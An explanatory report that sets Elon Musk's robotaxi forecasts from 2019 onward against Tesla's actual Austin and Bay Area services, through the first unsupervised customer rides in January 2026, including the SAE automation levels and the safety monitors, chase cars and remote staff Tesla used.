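# Elon Musk's robotaxi forecasts compared with the January 2026 launch in Austin

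## Tesla's robotaxi service and what "driverless" can mean

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, opened a ride-hailing service called Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. It began with about ten cars, which drove themselves while a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised robotaxis since 2019, when he expected them "next year" (Condon, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, 2025). A month after the opening, Musk projected that the service could reach half the US population by the end of 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car on 22 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026).

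How far the forecasts missed depends partly on what "robotaxi" and "driverless" mean. People have used these words for cars with an employee at the steering wheel, cars with an employee in the passenger seat and cars with nobody in them.

### The service and the software

Ordering a ride works much as it does with Uber. Tesla's help page, *Robotaxi*, tells customers to open an app, enter a destination inside the service area (the mapped zone where the cars pick up and drop off riders) and confirm the fare. The car waits seven minutes at the pickup point. The rider gets in, taps "Start Ride", and can have the car pull over or stop along the way. These steps are the same whether or not an employee is on board.

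Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a different product. It is driver-assistance software for cars that Tesla's customers own, and it can steer, change lanes, turn at junctions and park. On its page for the software, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla warns that the feature does "not make the vehicle autonomous" and that the owner is responsible for the car's speed and control whether the software is on or off. By Tesla's account, the owner is therefore still the driver even if the car crosses a city without anyone touching the wheel.

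Musk said that the robotaxis would run an improved version of FSD, the software in customers' cars. According to Tesla's owner's manual, the software in those cars builds a model of the surroundings from cameras on all four sides, and an on-board computer then runs neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to choose the car's path. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* describes the Austin launch as the first significant test of fully autonomous cars that use cameras and "end-to-end" AI, in which a learned system handles every step from image to driving command. Waymo, the Alphabet company that is Tesla's main US rival, uses lasers and radar as well as cameras.

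This shared origin explains why Musk's forecasts could be so large. If the robotaxi software runs on the cars Tesla already sells, an over-the-air update could in principle turn millions of privately owned cars into robotaxis, and Musk has said that it would. A company that had to build and equip each robotaxi separately could hardly forecast a million of them. But Musk's forecasts depend on Tesla improving the software until it no longer needs an attentive driver.

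### Who watches the road

The usual terms for that step come from SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. At Level 0 the car gives at most warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 it assists with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. SAE's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that at all three of these levels the human is driving and must watch the road constantly, even with feet off the pedals. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online glossary, reduces these levels to one test: if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. At Level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, but a human must take over when it asks. A Level 4 system also works only under limited conditions but never needs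 a human to take over; SAE's example is a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 system can do the same everywhere and in all conditions.

An SAE level applies to whichever driving feature is switched on, so the same Tesla could be Level 2 on one trip and Level 4 on another. SAE International assigns the level by the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Someone who stares at a phone while cruise control is running is still the driver. A Level 2 system therefore can't become Level 4 through flawless trips alone, because the developer also has to stop relying on the person.

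In practice, a company removes that person in stages. With **a driver at the wheel**, the employee watches the road and can steer or brake immediately. FSD (Supervised) works this way for customers, and most companies begin their tests this way too.

Moving the safety monitor, a Tesla employee who can stop the car or take over, to the passenger seat makes the car look closer to driverless on video, but is arguably less safe than having a driver at the wheel. The monitor still watches the road but has no steering wheel. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a kill switch that halts the car, after which the monitor has to get out, sometimes in the middle of the road, and walk round to the driver's seat. Futurism reported that in the first week of service, a robotaxi that had just dropped off its rider got stuck leaving a tight parking lot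 and appeared to back into a parked car, and the monitor changed seats and drove it away.

A **chase car** is a second car that follows the robotaxi, carrying staff who can see trouble but can't press the robotaxi's brakes. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Tesla used chase cars in some cases in June 2025, alongside the monitors, with remote drivers as a further backup.

The last arrangement is **remote staff only**. Tesla calls a ride "unsupervised" when none of its employees is in the car, but that label doesn't indicate how closely someone elsewhere is watching. Shortly before the Austin launch, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, distinguished between two kinds of remote work. If the remote worker can look away until the car asks for help, he said, the arrangement resembles that of other US robotaxi companies.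 If the worker has to notice a danger that the car has missed and step in, he considers the vehicle supervised and not autonomous, even though the supervisor is not in the car.

Tesla places itself on the autonomous side of this line. Its policy director, Karen Steakley, wrote to Senator Edward Markey in March 2026 that remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto connect only when the car or a rider requests help. They can talk to the rider, suggest a path, nudge the car a short distance, unlock its doors or restart its systems. As a last resort they may drive the car, taking control only when it is at or near a standstill and never exceeding 10 miles per hour. Remote driving complicates the label a little. According to a 2021 interview on the SAE standard in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, a car counts as Level 3 if a remote human drives it past an obstacle and as Level 4 if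 it gets past by following instructions.

No one outside Tesla knows how often any of this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey asked, including Tesla, refused to disclose the figure. A car that needs remote help once a month and one that needs it on every trip are both "unsupervised" in Tesla's sense, but the difference would matter a good deal to anyone planning a large fleet. Koopman says in *Explainer-How is Tesla expected to remotely control its robotaxis* (Kirkham, Shirouzu and colleagues, 2025) that when cars are driven remotely, a dropped connection at the worst moment may never happen with ten cars and careful preparation, but with a million cars "it's going to happen every day".

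Tesla has been less forthcoming about which SAE level it claims. Before the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked the company for its position on the level, according to a list of the agency's questions published by the news site Electrek. When NHTSA followed up in July with questions about the service, including the size of the fleet, Tesla asked the agency to keep the answers confidential, Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported. Steakley's letter gives a hint by calling the Austin software an "automated driving system", a term that SAE reserves for Levels 3 to 5. She also dates Tesla's "fully autonomous rideshare service" from June 2025, when every customer rode with a monitor.

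### Austin, from June to December 2025

Two months before the opening, Musk told investors that Tesla would start with 10 to 20 mid-size Model Y SUVs rather than the Cybercab, its purpose-built two-seater. In *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet*, Mathews (2025) pointed out that a service without safety drivers implied a move from Level 2 to Level 4, and that Tesla's executives gave few details of how the company would do this. By May, Musk was describing a more cautious plan in which the cars would keep to the parts of Austin that were safe for them, avoid difficult intersections and have humans monitoring them.

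The service that opened on 22 June fitted this description. Reporters put the fleet at ten or a dozen cars, confined to the south of the city. They ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, with restrictions in bad weather, for a flat fare of $4.20. Tesla chose the riders, and most were online supporters of the company who had travelled to Austin for the launch, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm. The best available figure for the day's traffic is 112 rides over 499 miles, or about four and a half miles each. Fortune (2025) found it on a screen in a photograph posted by Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the programme.

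The test was small and had problems. The service started about two hours late, and some riders waited a long time or had to go looking for their car. One car, with the podcaster Rob Maurer in the back seat, began a left turn, swerved back, and briefly ended up in a lane for oncoming traffic, though no car was coming. It was also unclear how much the monitors could do. On many livestreams they kept a hand on a grip at the side of the passenger seat, and Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) guessed that it held emergency controls.

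In September, as the service expanded onto highways, Tesla moved the monitor from the passenger seat to the driver's seat. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested that regulation may have had more to do with the timing than the expansion did, and a Texas law on driverless cars had been due to take effect on 1 September. The move was a return to the first degree of supervision, so the service did not progress steadily towards driverless operation during 2025.

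On 14 December, a user of the social network X posted a video of a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody inside. Musk replied, "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." Licence plates compared in CleanTechnica's *Two Driverless Teslas Testing In Austin Caught On Camera* (2025) suggest there were at least two such cars. The tests were real progress, but people who ordered a robotaxi that day still found a monitor in it, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025). The article put the whole Austin fleet at 31 cars, based on an independent tracking site's count. On 24 December, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by EVBase (2025) that he had ridden around the city the previous Sunday in the passenger seat, with no monitor. He was not riding as a paying member of the public, and on the last day of the year Tesla had still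 not announced driverless rides for customers.

Koopman would date the launch earlier. He argued in June that, for safety, the launch comes the first time a company takes the safety driver out of the vehicle, because from then on any driving mistake can cause a crash, whether or not the company calls the trip a test. Driverless Teslas were sharing Austin's roads with pedestrians and cyclists by mid-December at the latest. For a forecast about a service, the relevant date is when customers could ride in them, which came later.

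### Why the Bay Area service is a different thing

On 31 July 2025 Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area through the same Robotaxi app, at first by invitation. *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Bay Area with drivers* (Fuentes, 2025) reported that a driver would sit behind the wheel while using the self-driving software. Tesla needed the driver because it held a charter permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which lets a human carry passengers in an ordinary car. The commission said in a statement, printed in full in *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, 2025), that Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle there, paid or unpaid, "with or without a driver".

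Tesla accepts this description when it writes to the regulator. In a February 2026 filing, it told the commission that its Californian rides use FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and that the driver decides whether to switch it on. Passengers can ask at the start of the ride for the human to drive instead. Tesla also pointed out that Californian law does not class cars with Level 2 systems as autonomous vehicles. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported that a state regulator later compared the service to an Uber driver who happens to use FSD.

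EVXL overstates the February filing by presenting it as an admission that the Austin service is also Level 2. In the filing, Tesla applies that label only to its California cars and describes Austin as "an autonomous rideshare service" with remote operators.

Tesla nevertheless calls both services Robotaxi. The table of Robotaxi cities in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, lists the Bay Area as "Safety Driver" and Austin as "Ramping Unsupervised". A combined total of Robotaxi cars or miles hides this distinction, because it includes the Bay Area's chauffeur service.

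### What a testable forecast has to specify

Counting Tesla's robotaxis requires a rule for which cars qualify. A human-driven Tesla in San Francisco, a monitored one in Austin and a customer's car that might one day receive an update provide very different grounds for saying that a robotaxi exists.

The next question is how many people the service reaches. "Half the US population" might mean the people who live inside a service area, or the people who can actually get a ride when they want one. In June 2025 these numbers were very different, because many people lived in the south Austin zone but only those Tesla had invited could ride. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, gave Condon a stricter standard on the opening day. He would consider the service a success when anyone in Austin could download the app and use a robotaxi, which he did not expect until 2028. That forecast specifies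 a population and a date, but it too does not address the remaining question.

What "driverless" means depends on who supervises the car. The supervisor may be a driver at the wheel, a monitor who can only stop the car, staff in a car behind, or remote workers who help only when the car signals for it. A forecast that doesn't specify the kind of supervision can come true with a human driver in every car.

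## Musk's recorded forecasts from 2019 to 2025

Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists several dates Musk gave for self-driving Teslas before he forecast a million robotaxis. In 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", and in October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. He made the million-robotaxi forecast on 22 April 2019 at Autonomy Day, a Tesla investor event in Palo Alto, California.

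### "Next year for sure"

Maxim's *Elon Musk Predicts 1 Million Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ By 2020* quotes Musk as saying "we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" in a year, "maybe a year and three months, but next year for sure".

Musk made the forecast conditional on regulatory approval. He said the robotaxis would come, but "not in all jurisdictions because we won't have regulatory approval everywhere". He was confident of approval somewhere "literally next year", as quoted in Inside Towers' *Musk Says Robotaxi is on Track but Faces Regulatory Hurdles*. His condition allowed for slow regulators but not for inadequate software, which Tesla's own website did allow for. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes* (2019) pointed out the next day that, according to the site, unsupervised use depended on "reliability far in excess of human drivers"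 and on billions of miles of evidence for it.

Musk based his argument on a computer chip that Tesla had designed to replace the Nvidia chips in its cars. He said, as quoted by New Atlas, that all Teslas then in production had "everything necessary for full self driving". Tesla (2019) had told investors much the same earlier that month. If this was right, only the software was missing. Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019) took the remark as an acknowledgement that the existing system couldn't handle every situation without a human. The hardware claim also covered only cars then being built. Tesla had switched to the new chip about a month earlier for its Model S and Model X and ten days earlier for the Model 3, so nearly every Tesla already on the road would have needed a new computer first.

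Musk relied on data from customers' cars to improve the software. He expected 500,000 of them to have the full set of eight cameras by the end of June 2019, and said that every mile they drove helped to train Tesla's neural networks, whether or not the driver had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Musk thought that simulation, which other companies used heavily for testing, could not capture the "long tail of weird things" that happen on real roads. He believed that the software was improving exponentially because more cars were supplying more data. Once it was good enough, Tesla could send it to all the cars at once. The live notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) quote him as saying, "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update".

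Of these steps, improving the software was the hardest to put a date on, because nobody knew how much data would be enough. In a plan published in July 2016, Tesla expected worldwide regulatory approval to take something like 6 billion miles of driving. Its cars were then learning from just over 3 million miles a day, a rate that would have reached the total in 2,000 days, or early in 2022. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy told investors that customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The two totals don't measure quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough, but Tesla was still putting safety monitors in its robotaxis when it reached 6 billion miles.

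Musk also gave a three-step timetable on stage. Tesla would be "feature complete" during 2019, meaning that the software could attempt every part of a drive while a human watched. Around the second quarter of 2020, Tesla would be confident enough to say that the person in the car needn't pay attention. Towards the end of 2020, regulators in at least some places would agree. The first step is still Level 2 driving. Everything else depends on the second, which Musk expected roughly six months after the first.

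### What a robotaxi was supposed to earn

Musk presented the cars as a source of income. Owners could add a car to the "Tesla Network" through an app and withdraw it when they wanted it, and Tesla would supply its own cars in places with too few private ones. He called this a combination of Uber and Airbnb in which Tesla would take "25 or 30% of the revenue". He said a privately owned car typically gets 10 to 12 hours of use a week, while one that drove itself might get 55 to 60, and from this he calculated a fivefold increase in the car's usefulness.

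The best-known figure from the presentation is $30,000 a year per car, but reports at the time differed on who would receive it. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* gave it as the owner's earnings. *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) gave it as gross profit for the owner and Tesla together, which would leave the owner $21,000 after Tesla took 30%.

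Even $21,000 may be too high, because Musk described Tesla's cut as a share of revenue, which is larger than profit. If a car collects $40,000 in fares and costs $10,000 to run, the gross profit is $30,000. Tesla's 30% of the fares would be $12,000, leaving the owner $18,000. Higher running costs would reduce the owner's share further.

Spread over 55 to 60 hours a week, a gross profit of $30,000 a year comes to about $10 an hour, which seems fairly modest for a taxi with no driver to pay. It would be harder for a million cars to earn that much, since together they would have to make $30 billion of gross profit a year and find riders for about 55 million hours of driving every week. Analysts at the time expected Tesla to report a net loss of about $305 million for the first quarter of 2019. Musk told investors that he expected to be "extremely cash flow positive" once the fleet was active.

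He also estimated that a fully autonomous Tesla would be worth about $200,000 as part of the network, according to Electrek's *Tesla unveils ‘Robotaxi’ plan for self-driving ride-sharing network next year*. Tesla was selling such cars from less than $50,000, so he said it was "financially insane" to buy any other make. But the same estimate gave Tesla a strong reason to keep the cars. Tesla did intend to turn leased cars into robotaxis when customers returned them, yet the plan still depended on selling most of its cars for about a quarter of what Musk thought they would soon be worth.

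It is uncertain how seriously Musk meant these numbers. According to a reporter's post reproduced in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019), he was asked where some of the figures came from and answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there". It is unclear which figures he meant, and he may have been joking. The remark is still a reason to treat the $30,000 as an illustration and to judge the forecast by its dates and number of cars.

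### Two readings of the million

On the same day, Musk said both that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road and that within a year it would have "over a million cars with the full self-driving computer, hardware, everything". The second forecast is about the equipment in the cars. The Truth About Cars printed it as "full self-driving, software… everything", which would make it a forecast about working self-driving cars, but New Atlas and CleanTechnica both have "hardware".

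News reports differed on what Musk had forecast. Reisinger and Electrek both wrote that a million cars would have the technology on board, ready for Tesla to switch on. The Star (2019) reported that a million Teslas would be "fully capable of driving themselves" by the middle of 2020. CBS News referred only to a million robotaxis.

Musk's timetable supports the equipment reading. His estimate of "a year, maybe a year and three months" from April 2019 ended in July 2020 at the latest, but he didn't expect any regulator to approve driverless operation until near the end of that year. He also spoke of having "the first operating robotaxis" in 2020, which would be odd if a million had already been operating since the summer. The figure of a million also fits car production quite well. Reisinger reports that Musk hoped to build 10,000 cars a week at some point in 2019. A year at that rate would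 add about half a million cars to the half million that already had the cameras, and the older cars could get the new computer later.

In his 2019 presentation, Musk said the million "robotaxis" would be "on the road" with "no one in them", earning money for their owners. A car that still needed its owner to watch the road could not do this, whatever computer it had. Someone considering a Tesla on the basis of this presentation would have had little reason to think that the million referred to computers.

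Even read as a claim about equipment, the forecast holds only if the 2019 computer was all that a car needed to drive itself. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Has Robotaxi Explaining to Do Before Launch* (2025), the Teslas of 2019 did not have the hardware to do so. Fortune (2025) counted two full upgrades of the on-board computer between the forecast and June 2025. The upgrades don't prove that the older computer could never have done the job. But by the end of 2025 no customer's car of any age was working as a robotaxi, so Musk's confidence was the only support for the claim about 2019 cars.

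### The critics, and the end of 2020

Critics questioned the plan the same day. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "a pipe dream" and "basically overpromising" in *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*, an Associated Press story published by The Christian Science Monitor. The story added that many experts didn't expect fully autonomous cars to be in widespread use for a decade or more. David Friedman of Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, accused Musk of "treating the public like guinea pigs" and said that data did not back up Tesla's claims. The Next Web noted that in January 2016 Musk had forecast fully self-driving Teslas by 2018, and asked who would be liable when a robotaxi crashed. Musk had said at the event that Tesla probably would be. Tesla's shares closed nearly 4% down.

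Ken Washington, Ford's chief technical officer, had also recently objected on technical grounds, saying that cars without lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), advanced radar and a 3D map were "not self-driving vehicles". Musk dismissed this view, calling lidar "a fool's errand". The people who doubted Musk's date were right by a wide margin, but Washington's position has been harder to defend since January 2026, when Tesla began carrying passengers in cars with no lidar and no employee inside.

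In April 2019, Waymo already had a ride service near Phoenix, but it was open only to a small group of people from an earlier test programme, and every car still had a human behind the wheel. Tesla had no ride service, yet Musk was forecasting that it would have a million driverless cars by the end of 2020. Investors may have been less sceptical of this than the share price suggested, since Bloomberg reported that Tesla raised billions of dollars in May 2019 on the strength of the forecast.

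Tesla missed the first of its three steps, feature-complete software by the end of 2019, according to Drive Tesla Canada's spring 2020 article *A RoboTaxi network could still come this year, pending regulator approval*. In April 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Functionality still looking good for this year. Regulatory approval is the big unknown." Electrek thought "functionality" probably meant the feature-complete software. If so, Musk had delayed the first step by a year while still presenting it as progress towards robotaxis, and had left out the second step, at which the driver stops paying attention.

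On an earnings call soon afterwards he softened further. "Punctuality is not my strong suit", he told an analyst, adding that he always came through in the end, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk admits Tesla's plan for a million-strong robotaxi network may not*. He had said almost the same at Autonomy Day, so the remark described his habits more than it explained the miss. He attributed the miss to regulation, but regulators can only refuse what a company offers them. The Associated Press had reported in 2019 that no federal law required advance approval for cars that met the safety standards and that most states were less strict than California, so a company with working software could have looked for a permissive state.

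Shaw (2020), in *Elon Musk Promised 1 Million Tesla Robotaxis by the End of 2020*, wrote that by December 2020 "not one robotaxi is available, let alone a million". Shaw dates Musk's forecast to October 2019, and the Associated Press' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025) dates nearly identical words to January 2024. Reports from Autonomy Day show that Musk said them in April 2019. The later dates look like mistakes, and they could lead someone counting his forecasts to count this one three times.

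### Deadlines from 2020 to 2024

For the next few years Musk mostly stopped giving numbers of robotaxis and gave dates for the software instead.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Robotaxi "functionality" ready | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | Cars drive themselves more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
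| April 2022 | Neural networks and cameras match or beat human drivers | End of 2022 | Missed |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release, at least in the US | End of 2022 | Partly met: FSD test software opened to all North American buyers in November, but drivers had to supervise it |
| May and July 2023 | Full autonomy, perhaps Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed |
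| October 2024 | Cybercab in production | Before 2027 | Met: slow production began in 2026 |

The table leaves out repeated forecasts. The two October 2024 entries come from Tesla's Cybercab unveiling, which Teslarati (2024) covered live.

Musk's forecasts were tolerably accurate when they concerned things Tesla could do largely by deciding to, such as releasing software to more customers or starting up a production line. Every clear miss in the table concerns how well the software would drive without help, which Tesla couldn't simply decide. The 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis combined a production target that was within reach with a software target that wasn't, which may be why it seemed plausible to people who knew the company's factories well.

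Musk grew more candid about his record but did not change his forecasts much. "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time", he said in July 2023, while predicting that Tesla's software would be better than a human by December. In October 2024 he admitted to being "a little optimistic with time frames". Readers could reasonably trust his forecasts less after these admissions, but Musk never said how much less, and his deadline was nearly always the end of the current year or the next.

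### A service with a date, January to June 2025

On the earnings call of 29 January 2025, Musk became much more specific, saying that Tesla would start a paid service in Austin in June. *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes him as saying that there would be Teslas "in the wild with no one in them, in June, in Austin", and that this was "not some far-off mythical situation". Fortune (2025) reported from the same call that he expected Tesla to be operating in "several cities" by the end of the year and hoped that owners could add their own cars in 2026.

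This forecast was far easier to check than the one in 2019 because it named a city, a month and the kind of supervision. Tesla got the city and the month right, but when the service opened on 22 June, every car had an employee in the passenger seat, whereas Musk had forecast "no one in them". He had named that opening day only a few weeks ahead, and with the word "tentatively". He also set 28 June for the first time a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home, and a Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles with nobody on board. His dates could be accurate when they were only a few weeks away and the work was presumably nearly finished.

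Musk also made much larger forecasts about customers' cars. In April 2025 he predicted millions of Teslas "operating autonomously in the second half of next year", and said he was confident that customers would get unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025. Electrek commented that he had said something similar every year for a decade.

A month later, on 20 May, he gave CNBC a smaller number, saying there would probably be "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million, Teslas doing self-driving" in the United States by the end of 2026. He also ruled out any need for passengers to watch the road: "Like you're asleep and you wake up at your destination" (Gambrell and Condon, 2025, *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas*). FSD (Supervised) doesn't meet that standard, however many cars use it. The forecast is for a number of cars, not rides, so a customer's own Tesla would qualify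 if it could drive while its owner slept.

In the same round of interviews, Musk said that a "geofence", or mapped boundary, would keep the first Austin robotaxis to the safest parts of the city. This was sensible, and other companies had started the same way. But at Autonomy Day he had said, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." By that standard, the Austin service wasn't real self-driving. One software update can make a million robotaxis if the cars can drive anywhere, but if Tesla has to prepare and test each area, the service grows city by city, and there is much less reason to expect it to spread over the country in a few months.

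### Half the population, "probably"

On 23 July 2025, a month after the Austin service opened, Musk told investors that by the end of the year Tesla would "probably have autonomous ride hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." He called this "at least our goal" and said it was "subject to regulatory approvals".

Musk hedges this forecast several times. The first "probably" applies to the event and the second to its size. In the next sentence he calls the forecast a goal, which he could miss without having been wrong. He also makes it depend on regulators, as he did in 2019. Someone defending Musk could fairly say that he never promised half the population, and news reports that dropped the "probably" made him sound surer than he was.

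But "probably" still means more likely than not, and it should excuse a near miss more readily than a result hundreds of times smaller. Half the US population is about 170 million people. Stumpf added up the populations of the places where Tesla was operating or where Musk had said it would expand (Austin, San Francisco, Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami and Las Vegas) and got 15.25 million, or around 4.5% of the country. The total depends on how each city's boundary is drawn, and counting whole metropolitan areas would give a larger share, though still far less than half. So the forecast would have failed even if Tesla had completed every expansion on that list by December.

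Musk also did not say whether half the population would be able to get a ride or would only live inside a service area. By autumn, his forecasts no longer mentioned population.

### From half the country to parts of Austin

In September 2025 Musk wrote that there "should be no safety driver by end of year". On the earnings call of 22 October, he changed the target as he spoke, according to the AlphaStreet transcript. He first expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of 2025. In the next sentence this became "at least in parts of Austin" and "within a few months". A little later he expected no safety drivers in Austin within a few months, without mentioning the end of the year. His first version on the call was wrong, but the loosest was about right, since Tesla began unsupervised rides in a few cars exactly three months later.

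For the rest of the country, he now expected Tesla to be operating in "about eight to 10 metro areas" by the end of the year, including places in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, depending on "various regulatory approvals". Even the ten largest metropolitan areas in the United States hold only about a quarter of the population, so this was a large retreat from his July forecast, although Musk did not present it as one. He said that Tesla was being "paranoid" about deployment because a single accident would be front-page news around the world. That is a good reason to go slowly, but it was equally good in July, and he had already made the same point about headlines in January.

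Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had logged more than 250,000 miles in Austin and more than 1 million in the Bay Area. About four-fifths of the miles came from the Bay Area service, which had a human driver. He said the Austin miles were driven with no one in the driver's seat, which seems to conflict with reports that Tesla had moved its monitors into that seat in September.

Also in October, Musk said on a podcast that Tesla would "probably" have 1,000 cars or more in the Bay Area by the end of the year and "probably 500 or more in the greater Austin area". In November he said that the fleet would double. Stumpf pointed out that Tesla had fewer than 250 cars at the time, so doubling could not produce even the 500 that Musk had forecast for Austin alone.

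Musk's July target was a share of the population, about 170 million people. He then forecast a number of metropolitan areas, and by December he was promising only to remove the monitors from the Austin cars before the year ended, a forecast that a single car could have fulfilled. Because the units kept changing, each new target could sound like the next stage of the same plan, which made it harder to see how much smaller it was.

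### 31 December 2025

The forecast did not come true in time. Stumpf reported that on December 31, Tesla employees were still riding in the Austin robotaxis with a finger near an emergency switch in the door handle. The driverless tests earlier that month had not yet led to driverless rides for customers.

The service was operating in two places, Austin and the Bay Area, instead of eight to ten, and the Bay Area cars had human drivers. An analysis that Stumpf cites put the Austin fleet at about three dozen cars, compared with the 500 that Musk had forecast about ten weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* used a slightly lower figure. The Bay Area had fewer than 150 cars, compared with a forecast of 1,000. Across both places, Tesla had about an eighth of the cars that Musk had expected, and most of them had drivers. These are outside estimates, since Tesla did not publish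 the size of its fleet, but they would have to be several times too low for either forecast to be close to correct.

Patrick George, the editor-in-chief of the car site InsideEVs, tried the Austin service in the last weeks of December. Even within the service area, the app sometimes turned him away because of high demand, and when it didn't, he often waited 15 to 25 minutes for a ride downtown. He saw far more Waymo cars than Teslas.

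At the end of 2025, several million people lived in or near the two service areas and could try to order a car with a Tesla employee in it, but nobody could order an unsupervised Tesla.

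## Press and rider accounts of the January 2026 rides

On Thursday 22 January 2026, Musk wrote on X, "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car." He attached a video from a user called @TSLA99T, who had written, "I am in a robotaxi without safety monitor". According to Gizmodo (2026), the video was filmed from the back seat and shows a Tesla waiting at a red light with nobody behind the wheel. @TSLA99T was a former Tesla AI engineer, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Is Now Publicly Driving With Nobody Inside* (2026).

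The same day, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that rides without monitors were "now publicly available". He said Tesla would start with only "a few unsupervised vehicles" alongside the monitored ones and increase the share without monitors over time. Electrek's *Tesla is (still) trying to deceive investors into thinking it has SF* quotes Tesla's 28 January letter to shareholders, in which the company said it had begun removing the monitor from customer rides "on a limited basis".

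Tesla had been running empty cars around Austin since December, then let employees ride in them, and in January opened the rides to customers. The Model Ys still had steering wheels, but nobody inside could use them to take over if the software made a mistake. Tesla North reports that tugging on the wheel brought up a warning on the screen, and that the car would pull over if a passenger kept interfering.

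Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) called the January rides "actual robotaxi rides", in contrast to the seven months of monitored ones. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% that day, while those of Uber and Lyft fell more than 3% before partly recovering. Tesla still had remote staff and, as soon emerged, employees following in other cars, so Tesla North was wrong to write that the company had removed the "final layer of human oversight".

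### How many cars there were

Tesla gave no figure beyond "a few", so the estimates come from outside the company. Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, reverse-engineered the Robotaxi app to track which cars were available. His tracker had found 32 different Model Ys in Austin, usually with fewer than ten running at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Tesla North put the fleet at around 50 without giving a source. Most of the cars in each total had safety monitors.

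A count like McKanna's can be too low because it misses cars no one has seen yet, or too high because it includes both a retired car and its replacement. Electrek thought most of the "new" robotaxis spotted in late January were replacements.

On Tesla's earnings call of 28 January, an investor asked whether the company could confirm the roughly 200 vehicles that public tracking showed. According to the transcript published by VectorShift, Musk answered that "well over 500" were carrying paid customers across the Bay Area and Austin, and Elluswamy added that the number on the road varied with demand. Neither gave a figure for Austin alone or for the unsupervised cars. Musk's total included the Bay Area cars, which had human drivers.

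Later counts suggest that "a few" probably meant no more than eight cars in January, when Tesla had only just begun. At the end of March, Electrek (2026) estimated from sightings on social media that four to eight Model Ys were running without a monitor. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* later reported that, according to the tracker, the unsupervised fleet in Austin had peaked at eight.

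### The chase cars

Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, also rode in one of the unsupervised cars on 22 January. His video shows two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind it. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) reported this within hours and concluded that Tesla had just moved the monitors into the cars behind. It said the black cars "undoubtedly" held staff ready to intervene, but this was an inference.

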